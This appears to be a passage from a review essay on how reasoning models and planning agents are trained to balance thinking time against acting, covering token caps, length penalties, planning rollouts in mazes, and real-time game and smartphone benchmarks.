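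Hou and colleagues found that after training with a token cap, a smaller model used far fewer phrases of hesitation and self-correction and did slightly less checking, while calculation took up a larger share of the text. The tests allowed 32,768 tokens, and the models often exceeded their training cap on hard problems. The smallest model, trained with a final cap of 2,000 tokens, averaged 5,631 on AIME, so it hadn't learned to stop at 2,000 on every question.

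Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a target B for the average length and let the price find its own level. A response of L tokens earns

r − λ · max(L/B − 1, 0),

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch of questions, the price λ changes by η · (average length/B − 1), where η is a small step size. The price rises when the batch is too long on average and falls when it is short enough. At zero, training carries on as if there were no target. With B = 2,000 and λ = 0.3, a right answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.85. A ceiling on λ ensures that even the longest right answer never earns less than a wrong one.

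Tokens up to B carry no penalty. When the researchers penalized every token instead, responses shrank to almost nothing early in training, and accuracy fell with them. That model partly recovered but ended up less accurate and wordier than the one trained without a penalty on the first B tokens.

But leaving some tokens unpenalized weakens the advantage of an average limit over a cap. If the technician's first four ticks carry no penalty, both jobs will use at least four, because each tick helps. The average can then be four only if both use exactly four, as they would under a cap. LACONIC can give hard questions more than B tokens only to the extent that easy questions finish below B without a penalty. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that the unpenalized tokens can reduce average reward by at most B divided by the maximum response length. In their main experiment, that bound is 2,000/4,000,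 or 50 percentage points, which is too loose to be reassuring.

Starting from DeepScaleR, LACONIC averaged 50.3% on four maths tests with 2,462 tokens. In the same comparison, a ThinkPrune model averaged 49.7% with 2,819 tokens, and ordinary GRPO averaged 48.4% with 3,484 tokens. The table gives results before and after training from both papers. Their overall averages aren't comparable because the papers used different sets of tests.

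| Method | Starting model | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune, staged to 2,000 | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 56.8 → 57.4 | 10,355 → 3,574 | 29.4 → 27.1 |
| ThinkPrune, staged to 2,000 | DeepScaleR 1.5B | 65.7 → 63.2 | 5,914 → 3,370 | 40.3 → 36.5 |
| ThinkPrune, staged to 2,000 | QwQ-32B | 85.6 → 82.4 | 8,763 → 4,494 | 78.8 → 72.5 |
| LACONIC, B = 1,500 | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 46.7 → 44.6 | 9,940 → 2,914 | 30.0 → 24.2 |
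| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | DeepScaleR 1.5B | 51.1 → 50.3 | 5,176 → 2,462 | 38.8 → 34.8 |

### When shorter reasoning loses accuracy

In every row, accuracy on AIME, the hardest test for most of these models, changed more for the worse than the average. AIME has only 30 problems, so any single row is weak evidence, but the pattern is consistent. It also appeared when Liu, Zhao and colleagues changed only the budget, lowering B from 2,000 to 1,000. Accuracy on the easier MATH test fell from 85.6% to 83.8%, while accuracy on AIME fell from 34.8% to 28.1%.

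Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that such losses come from poor training methods rather than short reasoning. Their recipe uses a plain 4,000-token cap, replaces uninformative questions as described above, and stabilises the training updates in two other ways. It cut a 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose at least slightly on all five maths tests. This is good evidence that much of the original reasoning was unnecessary.

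Liu, Dong and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 29.8% to 34.4% on AIME while writing about 3,600 tokens per problem, but it might have scored higher if trained to write longer responses. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same starting model on the same problems, scored 38.8% with about 8,100 tokens in the LACONIC tests. The two training runs differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. When Liu, Dong and colleagues applied their recipe with a 6,000-token cap to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to the training problems, and recovered the loss by blending the new model with the old one, which made responses longer.

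He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled many responses to each question from Qwen3 models and compared the accuracy of long and short ones. Length made little difference on questions the models nearly always or almost never got right. On questions they got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and lower for much shorter or longer ones.

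Part of that peak comes from the method, because the researchers measured length relative to the correct responses, which cluster around their average. The comparison also doesn't show that length itself affects correctness, since a model may write more because it has already made a mistake. The finding about hopeless questions applies only to the lengths these models wrote, so a much longer attempt might still succeed.

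He and colleagues also found that a length penalty can backfire. They trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the response's length as a fraction of the maximum. Responses got shorter at first, with little loss of accuracy, but later got longer again, mainly because wrong answers grew. They suspect that continued pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so it rambled. Their alternative splits the responses to each question into a shorter and a longer half, and rewards responses for being closer in length to the more accurate half. One model trained this way used 37% fewer tokens than before training.

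Brief pressure to shorten responses seems to do less harm. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) alternated long phases of training for accuracy with short phases of compression. Fifteen compression steps shortened one model's responses by 21% and lowered its accuracy by less than a point. Another model's responses became 16% shorter in 20 steps, but after 90 more steps of training for accuracy they were back to 97% of their original length, and the model had gained a point of accuracy.

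The effects of a tight cap early in training may be hard to undo. Li and colleagues found that coding models that started with a small cap wrote shorter and less varied responses even after the cap was raised. Tighter caps and longer training under them strengthened the effect, and beyond some point the models hardly recovered. Shortening responses can also cause losses that accuracy on maths and code doesn't measure. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for shortening reasoning often made models less safe, more prone to invent facts, or less reliable across languages.

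### A loss that familiar problems don't show

In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a loss that the usual way of choosing a cap would miss. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 900 algebra problems, rewarding only correct answers. A typical problem asked for |n| · |m|, where n/m is a polynomial's largest rational root in lowest terms. For 144x³ − 276x² − 104x − 9, the root is 9/4 and the answer is 36.

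The researchers varied the token cap in training from 128 to 4,096. They tested each model on 100 new problems of the same kind and 100 of an unfamiliar kind, which required evaluating an expression with mixed arithmetic operations. They counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts was right, and averaged the results over three training runs.

Accuracy on the familiar problems peaked with a cap of 256 tokens and then fell slightly, while accuracy on the unfamiliar ones kept rising up to a cap of 4,096. A trainer who set the cap by testing on additional root problems would have chosen 256.

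In this first comparison, each model had the same cap in the test as in training, so the short-cap models might have run out of tokens. Xue and colleagues repeated the test with a cap of 4,096 tokens for every model. The pattern was the same, so the difference came from what the models had learned in training. Counting single attempts instead of ten also gave the same overall pattern.

With caps of 128 and 256 tokens, reward stayed near zero for a long stretch of training, then began to rise just as responses suddenly became much shorter. This suggests the models had learned to answer with little written reasoning. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, responses grew throughout training.

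One sample problem asks for the smallest root of 5x³ + 13x² + 4x − 4 = 0, whose roots are −2, −1 and 2/5. The model trained with a 128-token cap wrote only the final answer, 2, which is correct. The model trained with a 256-token cap also answered 2, but the answer didn't come from its stated reasoning. It gave the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2 and called −2 the smallest, though −4 is smaller. The model trained with a 4,096-token cap listed possible roots and tested them one by one.

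Xue and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations. One is that making a model repeat the same operation many times to reach the answer can rule out solutions that fit only the training examples. They prove this for a toy task in which a rule must move each point on a ring to the correct next point, with one point left out of training. A rule applied once can fit all the other points and still send the missing one anywhere. If the model must apply its rule k times, for most large k and a suitable ring size, only the correct overall mapping fits the training points.

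In the other explanation, shortcuts remain possible when the model has more steps, but training favours them less. Suppose the task is to multiply by 2, and each step can multiply by at most 1.1. With one step, the model has to memorise corrections for the training examples, and those corrections don't help on other inputs. Eight steps let it multiply by up to 2.14, so it can use the general procedure without memorising corrections. Training methods that discourage complicated solutions then favour that procedure.

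A second experiment, which fits these arguments more closely, trained a network that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly on an artificial task of following links through a sequence of symbols. Accuracy on familiar sequences was nearly 100% after two passes, while accuracy on unfamiliar ones kept improving up to about 44 passes.

A simpler possibility is that the short caps trained away the language model's habit of writing out arithmetic step by step, which it probably had before this training began. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems would then rise with the cap because longer caps weakened the habit less, even if the model had learned nothing more general about roots. The model's score on the arithmetic problems before this training would help to decide between these explanations. If it matched the score of the model trained with a 4,096-token cap, loss of the habit would be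 the more likely explanation.

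## Agents that learn when to plan within a fixed episode

A language model working on a maths problem reasons once and then answers, but an agent in a longer episode can alternate between acting and thinking. Every pause to think leaves less time to act, so training has to teach the agent when a pause is worthwhile. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained an agent to do this, and the only penalty for thinking was the time it took.

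### Twenty seconds in a maze

The task is a four-by-four grid with walls and one hidden goal. A player who walks off one side of the grid reappears on the opposite side. The player first has to search for the goal. On reaching it, the player earns a reward, jumps to a random square and can then return to the same goal for another reward, repeating this until the 20-second episode ends.

The agent is a recurrent neural network, so its internal state carries over from one step to the next. Its input includes its position, the walls, its last action and reward, and the time since the episode began. At each step it either moves in one of four directions or performs a rollout, which is an imagined route. In a rollout, the agent samples moves from its current policy and predicts where they lead using a model of the maze that it learned in training. The rollout ends after eight imagined moves, or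 sooner if it reaches the square where the agent expects the goal to be. The network then receives the list of imagined moves and a signal for whether they reached the goal, while the agent's real position stays the same.

Jensen and colleagues set each move to take 400 milliseconds and each rollout to take 120, however many imagined moves the rollout contained. An agent that never planned could make 50 moves per episode. They did not specify when or how often the agent should plan. Training maximised the total undiscounted reward collected before time ran out. The time limit was part of the task and the agent could observe the time, as Pardo and colleagues recommend.

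Every return trip earns the same reward, so the agent only has to compare the time a rollout takes with the time it saves. A rollout takes as long as 0.3 of a move, so it is worth doing if it shortens the trip by more than 0.3 moves on average. The technician also needed to know the average reward rate, because diagnosis changed the chance of success, while planning here only changes how long success takes.

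After eight million training episodes, the agents took close to the shortest possible routes, both while searching and on return trips. About 30% of their steps were rollouts, which works out to roughly 19 rollouts and 44 moves per episode. The rollouts took up about 11% of the time. The agents planned most at the start of a trip and far from the goal, and sometimes performed several rollouts in a row.

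Jensen and colleagues then checked whether the planning helped. They stopped each agent just after it first found the goal, made it perform a set number of rollouts, and allowed none on the way back. The more rollouts it performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to get back. But 15 rollouts take as long as four and a half moves, so an agent that planned until its route stopped improving would probably lose more time than it saved. The improvement was much weaker when the researchers withheld the results of the rollouts, so it didn't come just from running the network for longer.

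Forbidding rollouts reduced the reward per episode, and so did shuffling their timing while keeping their number the same. The shuffling test is more informative because the agent spent just as much time thinking and lost reward only by thinking at the wrong moments. The agents that were forbidden rollouts had trained with them available throughout, and an agent trained without them might have learned to manage better.

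### How people and rats compare

Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to 94 people online, who earned a small bonus for each completed trip. In some episodes the screen showed the best route, which let the researchers measure how long each person took to see the maze and press a key without planning. They used these delays to estimate the thinking time behind every other move. Like the agents, people thought longest before the first move of a trip and when they were far from the goal. Their thinking times averaged about 50 milliseconds longer than the agents'.

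For a closer comparison, the researchers moved the agent along each person's path and recorded its probability of starting a rollout at each square. This probability had a correlation of 0.186 with the person's thinking time. Distance to the goal alone was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.272. After controlling for distance, the agent's correlation fell to 0.070, which is reliably above chance but explains only about half a percent of the remaining variation. Estimates of thinking time on single moves are noisy, which limits how high any correlation can be. Still, most of the measured agreement between the agent and people reflects that both plan more when the goal is farther away.

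How much the agents plan also depends on the durations the researchers chose, which they list as one possible reason the agents thought less than people. In an alternative model, each imagined move takes 24 milliseconds, so a rollout that reaches a nearby goal in two moves takes 48 milliseconds, and one that runs to eight moves takes 192. Planning therefore takes less time near the goal and more time far from it, which tends to counteract the pattern in the main model.

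The same paper reanalyses recordings from three rats that alternated between a home well, which stayed the same for a session, and other wells chosen at random. After a rat left one well, the next supplied no chocolate milk for 5 to 15 seconds. Unlike people, the rats didn't wait longer before setting out when the home well was further away. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the rats could plan while drinking and during the delay, without giving up any reward.

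This is what opportunity cost predicts, but the evidence is weak because waiting time also included drinking and no rats did the task without the delay. The recordings do suggest that the rats were planning. While a rat stood still, activity in its hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, traced routes through the maze. These routes crossed walls less often than expected by chance. When a traced route led home, the rat's next move matched its first step 62% of the time, compared with 40% when the route did not lead home. The rat may already have been inclined to go that way, so the match doesn't prove that the traced route guided its choice.

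### Why reward alone can lead to thinking

A rollout gives the agent no new information, so with enough practice and a large enough network, an agent could in principle choose the best move from the maze alone. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask why training would ever produce thinking in that case.

Their model gives the agent a thought state in addition to the state of the world. A thought action changes only the thought state and earns no reward. It takes one step, and the discount factor γ applies as it does for any other action. They assume that rewards are never negative, since otherwise an agent might think just to put off a loss.

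Under these assumptions, the best policy never thinks. Suppose a policy thinks for k steps and then acts. The world hasn't changed in the meantime, so the agent could have taken the same action at once. All later rewards would then arrive k steps sooner and be worth 1/γ^k times as much. The proof requires γ to be below 1, because otherwise delay wouldn't make rewards worth less. It also requires a policy that can store the right response to every situation. Similar reasoning applies in Jensen's maze, where an agent that already knew the best move would save 120 milliseconds by skipping the rollout.

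Thinking can still appear on the way to the best policy. Reinforcement learning repeatedly shifts each choice towards whichever action currently has the highest value. In world state s, it selects a thought only if

γ · v(s, τ′) > the value of every action the agent could take now,

where τ′ is the thought state that the thought leads to and v(s, τ′) is the reward the agent can expect from there. So the agent must already behave better in τ′ than in its present thought state, by enough to make up for the delay. With γ = 0.9, the expected reward after the thought has to be at least 11% higher. Further thoughts are worth taking as long as each one passes the same test, which is the stopping rule for discounted reward from earlier.

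In one of Hanna and Corrado's examples, an agent walks along a corridor of ten squares with a reward at the right-hand end. It has two thought states, and its initial policy is to walk left in the first and right in the second. After one round of improvement, an agent in the first state switches to the second and then walks right. After four rounds, it walks right immediately if it is near the reward but still switches first if it is far away. After ten rounds, it never switches. Thinking, which here means switching states, let the agent use a skill it already had, and the agent stopped thinking once it could use that skill without switching.

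Jensen's agents behaved partly as this theory predicts. Networks of every size planned less as training went on, and smaller networks often planned more than larger ones. But the agents still planned on 30% of steps when training ended. Training had covered only about 3% of some 270 million possible mazes, so nearly every new maze was unfamiliar. Jensen and colleagues suggest that planning remains useful because both network size and experience are limited. A policy that never plans may be best in theory but impossible to learn with a realistic amount of training.

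Hanna and Corrado also tested whether thinking depends on skills the agent already has. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate a player in a five-by-five grid. The player announced "A" and headed for the lower right corner, or announced "B" and headed for the upper left, and often switched from one to the other on the way. The researchers then rewarded the network only for completing a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left.

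The network that could announce letters learned this much faster than an otherwise identical one that couldn't. Its announcements fell from about 30% of steps to about 15%, or roughly two per episode. It announced "A" before the first leg and "B" before the second. Networks without the imitation training learned nothing, whether or not they could announce letters. The imitation-trained network that couldn't announce letters made slow progress, apparently because a few consecutive moves down also set off its habit of walking to the lower right.

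Hanna and Corrado asked eleven language models to add five four-digit numbers. None got more than 7.2% right when asked directly. When the researchers wrote the correct partial sums into the prompt, leaving only one addition to do, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. So the models perform better in a different thought state, as the theory requires, but the test doesn't measure how often a model would write useful steps itself. That frequency matters in the researchers' analysis of goal-seeking tasks, where thinking makes reward easier to find if the chance of having the right thought, times the chance of success after it, exceeds the chance of success without it.

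### Charging a price for each plan

A trainer can also penalize the agent directly for thinking. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, using recurrent networks similar to Jensen's. Their agents chose what to think about as well as when to think.

In the simplest task, the agent chose between two or three snacks. Each time it considered a snack, it got one noisy sample of the snack's value. It lost 0.005 points for sampling the same snack again and 0.12 for switching to a different one. With three snacks, both people and the agent soon stopped paying attention to the worst one, where further thought was least likely to change the choice.

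The planning task used a branching tree of 11 states, each worth a gain or loss of up to 8 points. People had 15 seconds to choose a path and could see a state's points only while looking at it. The agent lost 0.24 points for each state it looked up. Its episodes ended after 100 steps, and its input included the elapsed time. It had to finish planning before its first move, whereas Jensen's agent alternated between planning and moving.

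Looking up 11 states takes far fewer than a hundred steps, so the penalty for each look probably determined when the agent stopped, whereas the people had a deadline. The comparison is therefore more informative about what people and agents think about than about how long they think. Both the people and the agent concentrated on states near the start and on paths that had yielded high rewards so far. A higher penalty strengthened the agent's preference for promising paths, so it affected what the agent thought about as well as how much it thought.

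Looking up an unknown value is closer to gathering evidence than to planning with what one already knows, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that gathering information played a large part in this task. In another of their tasks, which relied on memory, people memorised a loop of nine objects and then worked out whether a given stretch of it would earn points overall. The agent incurred a penalty of 0.02 for each object it looked up, and it chose the next object in the loop 97% of the time. Brain recordings suggested that people also went through the objects one at a time.

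In *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026), an agent had to reach a goal as quickly as possible, and time spent planning counted toward the total. At each decision, a controller chose between a fast reflex policy and a planner that searched a short, medium or long way ahead. A reflex move took one unit of time. A plan of k moves took 0.5k units to work out and k more to carry out, so a ten-move plan took 15 units.

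The reflex policy had learned from the planner on half of the tasks and was unreliable on the rest. For each of the last four decisions, the controller received a measure of how unsure the reflex policy was, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice. Its input didn't include a clock or a map. The table compares the average time the controller took with the time taken by simpler rules.

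| Task | Learned controller | Always plan, best length | Always reflex | Decisions left to reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 | 133.0 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 27.2 | 135.2 | 24% |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 30.0 | 132.4 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 56.2 | 51% |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 41.2 | 140.8 | 20% |

The last column counts decisions, and a single decision to plan covers many moves. In the robot-arm task, the controller chose reflex in 77% of its decisions, but about 64% of the moves would have come from plans if each plan ran to its end.

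Removing the measure of the reflex policy's uncertainty raised the average time across the five tasks from 24.1 to 36.8. Removing the record of recent decisions raised it to 43.5, probably because the controller could no longer detect whether it was making progress. Removing the distance to the goal had little effect.

When Labiosa and Hanna raised the penalty for planning, the controller planned less often, but the proportions of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. They conclude that it learned when to plan but not how long to plan. This may be because the penalty is 1.5 units per move whatever the plan's length, so raising it increases the penalty for short and long plans by the same proportion. The work a search requires usually grows faster than its depth, so a penalty based on the number of positions examined, which they mention as an alternative, would fall more heavily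 on long plans and might well change the mix. The figures are also averages across five tasks, and at the standard penalty the controller used almost only one plan length in four of them.

In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the reflex policy kept learning from the planner's moves. The controller planned less and less, until it relied on the reflex policy alone. Hanna and Corrado describe this outcome in their proof, and it was feasible here because there were few tasks to master. The planner also had a perfect model of the world, and the world did not change while it planned.

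### More steps or more reasoning?

In the web-browsing experiments of *Thinking vs. Doing*, the agent whose limit grew from 10 to 30 steps gradually shifted from reasoning to acting. With the limit fixed at 10, the agent took fewer and fewer steps as training went on. With the growing limit, it also took fewer steps at first, but the number rose again once the limit reached 30, and the agent went back to earlier pages and started new searches more often. Its reasoning before each step became shorter than it had been before training.

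This shift can't be due to reasoning using up the limit, because only actions counted towards it. A more likely explanation is that when the agent had room for further actions, they were more useful than further reasoning, since a new page can contain information the agent couldn't have found by reasoning. An experiment without training supports this. Asking the agent to check again after it declared a task finished raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Spending a similar number of tokens on longer reasoning before each step, or on a vote among several possible actions, gained less than 3%.

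Shorter reasoning may have led to mistakes. One agent, asked for a software project from 2022, noted that the project it had found was from 2021 and submitted it anyway. The paper suggests that longer reasoning at each step might prevent such mistakes. On WebArena, a second set of browsing tasks, the growing limit again did best, with a success rate of 26.1%, compared with 23.8% for a fixed limit of 10, 19.0% for a fixed limit of 30, and 18.3% for the untrained model.

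### Would a longer episode change how much an agent thinks?

*Thinking vs. Doing* retrained its agents under several limits, but thinking didn't count towards them. In the other studies, thinking took time or carried a penalty, but none retrained agents under several episode lengths. Jensen and colleagues used 20 seconds throughout, Chen and colleagues kept the limit at 100 steps, and Labiosa and Hanna varied the penalty for planning instead. These experiments therefore provide no direct evidence on whether an agent trained in five-second mazes would learn to plan less than one trained in sixty-second mazes.

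In Jensen's task, the difference should be small once the agent has found the goal. Except on the last trip, a rollout has to save 0.3 moves to be worthwhile, regardless of the episode's length. Suppose the best route takes three moves, but an agent that doesn't plan has a 10% chance of taking a wrong turn and needing five. A rollout always finds the best route. Acting at once takes 1.28 seconds on average and planning first takes 1.32, so the agent should normally act at once.

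With 1.5 seconds left, the agent should plan, because planning makes success certain while acting at once fails 10% of the time. With 1.25 seconds left, it should act at once again, because planning would make it late. So as the end approaches, the agent may need to think more or less, depending on exactly how much time remains. In this example the clock matters only in the last two seconds, which is a tenth of a 20-second episode but half of a four-second one. Jensen's main analyses sort rollouts by distance and by position within a trip, not by the time left, so they don't show whether the agents used their clock this way.

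Episode length would matter more in a task where the agent can reuse one plan for many later decisions. Jensen's agent jumps to a random square after each success, so it often needs a new route. If it always restarted from the same square, it could plan once and reuse that route for the rest of the episode, so a longer episode would justify more planning at the start.

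## Thinking while the world keeps moving

The maze in Jensen's experiments stays still while the agent plans. A driver has a harder problem, because the car keeps moving while the driver thinks. It may pass an exit before the driver decides whether to take it, and something has to steer in the meantime.

Reinforcement learning usually sidesteps this by pausing the simulated world until the agent has chosen an action. Real-time reinforcement learning removes the pause.

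### A fixed delay of one step

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent exactly one time step to choose each action. While the agent looks at state s and works out its next action a′, the world moves on to state s′ under the action a that the agent chose one step earlier. The chance of ending up with s′ and a′ together is

p(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s, a),

where p describes the world and π is the agent's policy. The policy needs a as well as s, because the action already under way determines where the next one will land.

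Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm, did worse on simulated robots with this delay than without it. Ramstedt and Pal attribute this to the extra step between choosing an action and seeing any effect, which the algorithm has to learn about from experience. Their own algorithm is designed to account for the delay, and it learned much faster and earned more reward than Soft Actor-Critic under the same conditions.

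The agent still can't choose how long to think. If it finishes early, its action waits for the next step, and if it needs more than one step, the designer has to split the computation into stages that each fit in one step.

### Letting the agent choose the delay

Muppidi and colleagues, whose work came up earlier for the way it discounts long decisions, let the agent choose its own delay. Their agent has three parts:

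- The planner is a neural network combined with a tree search, in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero. The search tries out sequences of moves in a simulator and concentrates on those the network rates highly. More simulations give better moves but take longer.
- The reflex policy is the same network without the search. It produces a move in about two milliseconds, well within one frame of the game.
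- The gate, as described earlier, sets the number of frames, k, that the planner gets. Its inputs are the game screen, the planner's internal features and the planner's estimate of how well the game is going.

In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, where k is between one and four, the reflex policy plays the first k − 1 moves while the search runs, and the planned move is played in the last frame. The search first simulates those reflex moves, so it plans from the position in which its move will be played. This requires a perfect simulator of the game.

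The planner runs 32 simulations per frame, whatever k is, so a longer plan uses no extra computation overall. In four frames, the agent can make four moves backed by 32 simulations each, or three reflex moves and one backed by 128. In the training simulator, a one-frame plan also takes effect before the world has moved, so planning causes delay only from the second frame on. Ramstedt and Pal's framework would have counted the first frame as a delay too.

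Speed Hex and Speed Go work like speed chess. The board doesn't change while a player thinks, but each simulation uses one tick of the player's clock. The gate also takes the remaining time as input, and it chooses 2, 8, 32 or 128 simulations per move in Hex and 16, 32, 64 or 96 in Go.

The researchers trained the planner first and then froze it, so the gate had to learn when that particular planner was worth waiting for. The gate received only the game's reward, with no separate penalty for thinking. Running the gate takes a tiny fraction of the time a search takes, so deciding how long to think barely delays the agent.

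The table compares the gate with the best single planning time in each game. The Hex and Go figures are average scores in head-to-head games, where 0.5 is an even result.

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Score with it | Score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 (+10.3%) |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 (+65%) |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 (+10.9%) |
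| Speed Hex | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Hand-written rules for allocating clock time did no better than 0.46 in Hex and 0.50 in Go. In Tetris, three frames was the best fixed choice, yet the gate never chose it. The gate mostly switched between very short and long plans, so three frames seems to have been a compromise that suited few positions.

The Snake result is weaker. When Muppidi and colleagues re-evaluated the gates as a baseline for another test, the Snake gate scored 15.18, only about 2% above the best fixed choice. The Tetris gate kept its gain, with a score of 44.0, while the Pac-Man gate's gain roughly halved, with a score of 2,246.

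The gates also worked when the game and the search ran on separate chips. Without retraining, scores at nine frames per second stayed close to those in simulation. This supports the way the simulator accounted for planning time, at least on hardware fast enough to finish the search before the move was due.

### Danger can lengthen thinking or cut it short

In Tetris, the gate almost always chose one frame when the board was about 5% full. It chose two or four frames when the board was 25 to 32% full and the stack was about 12 rows high. In Snake, it chose one frame on open boards and three when the snake's body left few safe ways forward. Three-frame plans rose from 3.2% of choices to 13.5% just after the snake ate and grew.

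In Pac-Man, by contrast, the gate chose less planning when ghosts were closer. It chose one frame when a ghost was close, two at medium distances, and four when the nearest ghost was far away. A caption in the paper describes deeper planning in dangerous states as the pattern in all three games, but the paper's account of Pac-Man contradicts this.

A small calculation shows how danger can push in both directions. Suppose a one-frame plan finds the right move 80% of the time and a four-frame plan 95% of the time, and the right move saves something worth L. The longer plan forgoes c points of ordinary play. There is also a probability q that disaster strikes during the extra three frames, before the plan is ready. The longer plan is better when

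L · [(1 − q) · 0.95 − 0.80] > c.

If q is zero, the condition is 0.15 · L > c, so higher stakes favour longer thinking. The coefficient on L falls to zero at q = 15.8%. At q = 20% it is −0.04, so no stakes are high enough to justify the longer plan.

A crowded Tetris board mainly raises L, because the stack stays where it is while the agent plans, although the falling piece gets closer to landing. A nearby ghost raises L too, but it also raises q, because the ghost keeps approaching while the agent thinks. How much q rises depends on the reflex policy. If the reflexes can dodge the ghost for three frames, the agent can still think safely.

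This explanation fits the gate's choices, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers recorded which planning times occurred in which positions, and those positions also differed in other ways. Moving a ghost closer while leaving everything else in place would test the explanation more directly.

The gate also seems to use elapsed time, especially in Pac-Man, where it plans less late in the episode. Blanking out the time input cut its Pac-Man score from 2,246 to 1,571 and its Tetris score from 44.0 to 37.6, but slightly raised its Snake score. The gate was never trained with a blank time input, so some of the drop in scores may come from the unfamiliar input.

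### Running out of clock

In the main experiments, a Hex player whose clock runs out continues with reflex moves. Muppidi and colleagues also tested a strict rule under which the player loses immediately.

Under the strict rule, the gate averaged 0.69 against the toughest fixed opponent, which used 32 simulations per move, and 0.89 against one that used 128. The researchers conclude that the strict game is easier because the gate can win many games just by not running out of time. With a 300-tick clock, for example, an opponent that spends 128 ticks on every move runs out during its third. It then loses under the strict rule, while under the other rule it keeps playing by reflex.

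The gate's advantage disappeared when the time limit was long enough that saving time had little value. With 5,700 ticks, enough for 44 moves of 128 simulations, it scored 0.49 against the 128-simulation player.

Under the two rules, a player should use its clock differently. If running out of time means losing, the player should hold some time in reserve. If it means playing by reflex, the player gives up only the advantage of a searched move over a reflex move. The player should then use the whole clock where searching helps most, and may reasonably have none left for the closing moves. Frazier and Yu found the same dependence on the penalty for lateness in a single decision rather than a whole game.

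### What an agent learns if thinking is free in training

The gate learned to be quick because slow decisions led to worse games. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent trains without that time pressure. Their simple Q-learning agent received a task with a deadline and a difficulty level, then chose one of five thinking modes, the higher ones more accurate but slower. One version of the agent trained with the clock running, while the other trained in a setting where thinking took no time. The researchers then tested both with the clock running.

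| Training | Slowest mode chosen | Missed deadlines | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock running | 21.2% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Thinking free | 93.6% | 79.0% | 16.1% |

When the agents faced a series of tasks in which slow thinking on one left less time for the next, the agent trained without time pressure on its thinking missed 88.9% of its deadlines, compared with 3.7% for the other agent.

The outcome is unsurprising in such a small problem, since the agent trained with no penalty for thinking had no reason to choose a less accurate mode. But reasoning language models usually train under similar conditions. A token cap or length penalty may limit how much they write, though the maths problem doesn't change while they work on it.

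### Language models in a world that doesn't wait

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that advance at a fixed rate. The player crosses a busy road in Freeway, collects disappearing food in Snake, and cooks with a partner in Overcooked. The gym measures time in tokens, and the game advances after every 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the setting. If the model has not produced an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing straight ahead.

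The researchers compared a fast agent, based on DeepSeek V3, with a planning agent based on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. At medium difficulty, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 with 4,000. By the time the agent finished a plan, the snake had moved, so following the plan steered the snake into a wall. The fast agent kept up at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

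R1 performed poorly as a fast agent when its reasoning was cut off at the time limit. It scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, because the cut usually came before it had chosen an action. A tree search is easier to interrupt because it can return the best move it has found so far at any time.

Wen and colleagues avoided this problem with AgileThinker, which runs both models at once. The planner reasons without interruption, and near the end of each step the fast model reads the unfinished reasoning and chooses an action. At medium difficulty, AgileThinker scored 0.90 at the slowest game speed and 0.58 at the fastest. In Muppidi's design, by contrast, the reflex moves don't use the background search.

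Part of AgileThinker's advantage may come from the extra computation of running two models. The advantage held when the researchers measured time by the clock instead of in tokens, though the game moved slowly, at six minutes per step. Nobody trained either model for this arrangement, and the researchers set the fast model's share of each step by hand.

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, tested models from 2025 on everyday tasks in a simulated smartphone whose clock runs while the model writes. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. More reasoning made OpenAI's GPT-5 better overall but worse at tasks like this:

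| GPT-5 reasoning effort | All tasks | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 18.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 34.6% | 2.3% |
| High | 42.1% | 0.0% |

When the researchers stopped counting the time spent writing, GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4% on the time-sensitive tasks, so it could do many of them but was too slow. Reasoning doesn't always cause this problem, though. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.1% on these tasks without its thinking mode and 8.5% with it. Froger and colleagues observed that the thinking version wrote more at each step but took fewer steps, which may have offset much of the delay.

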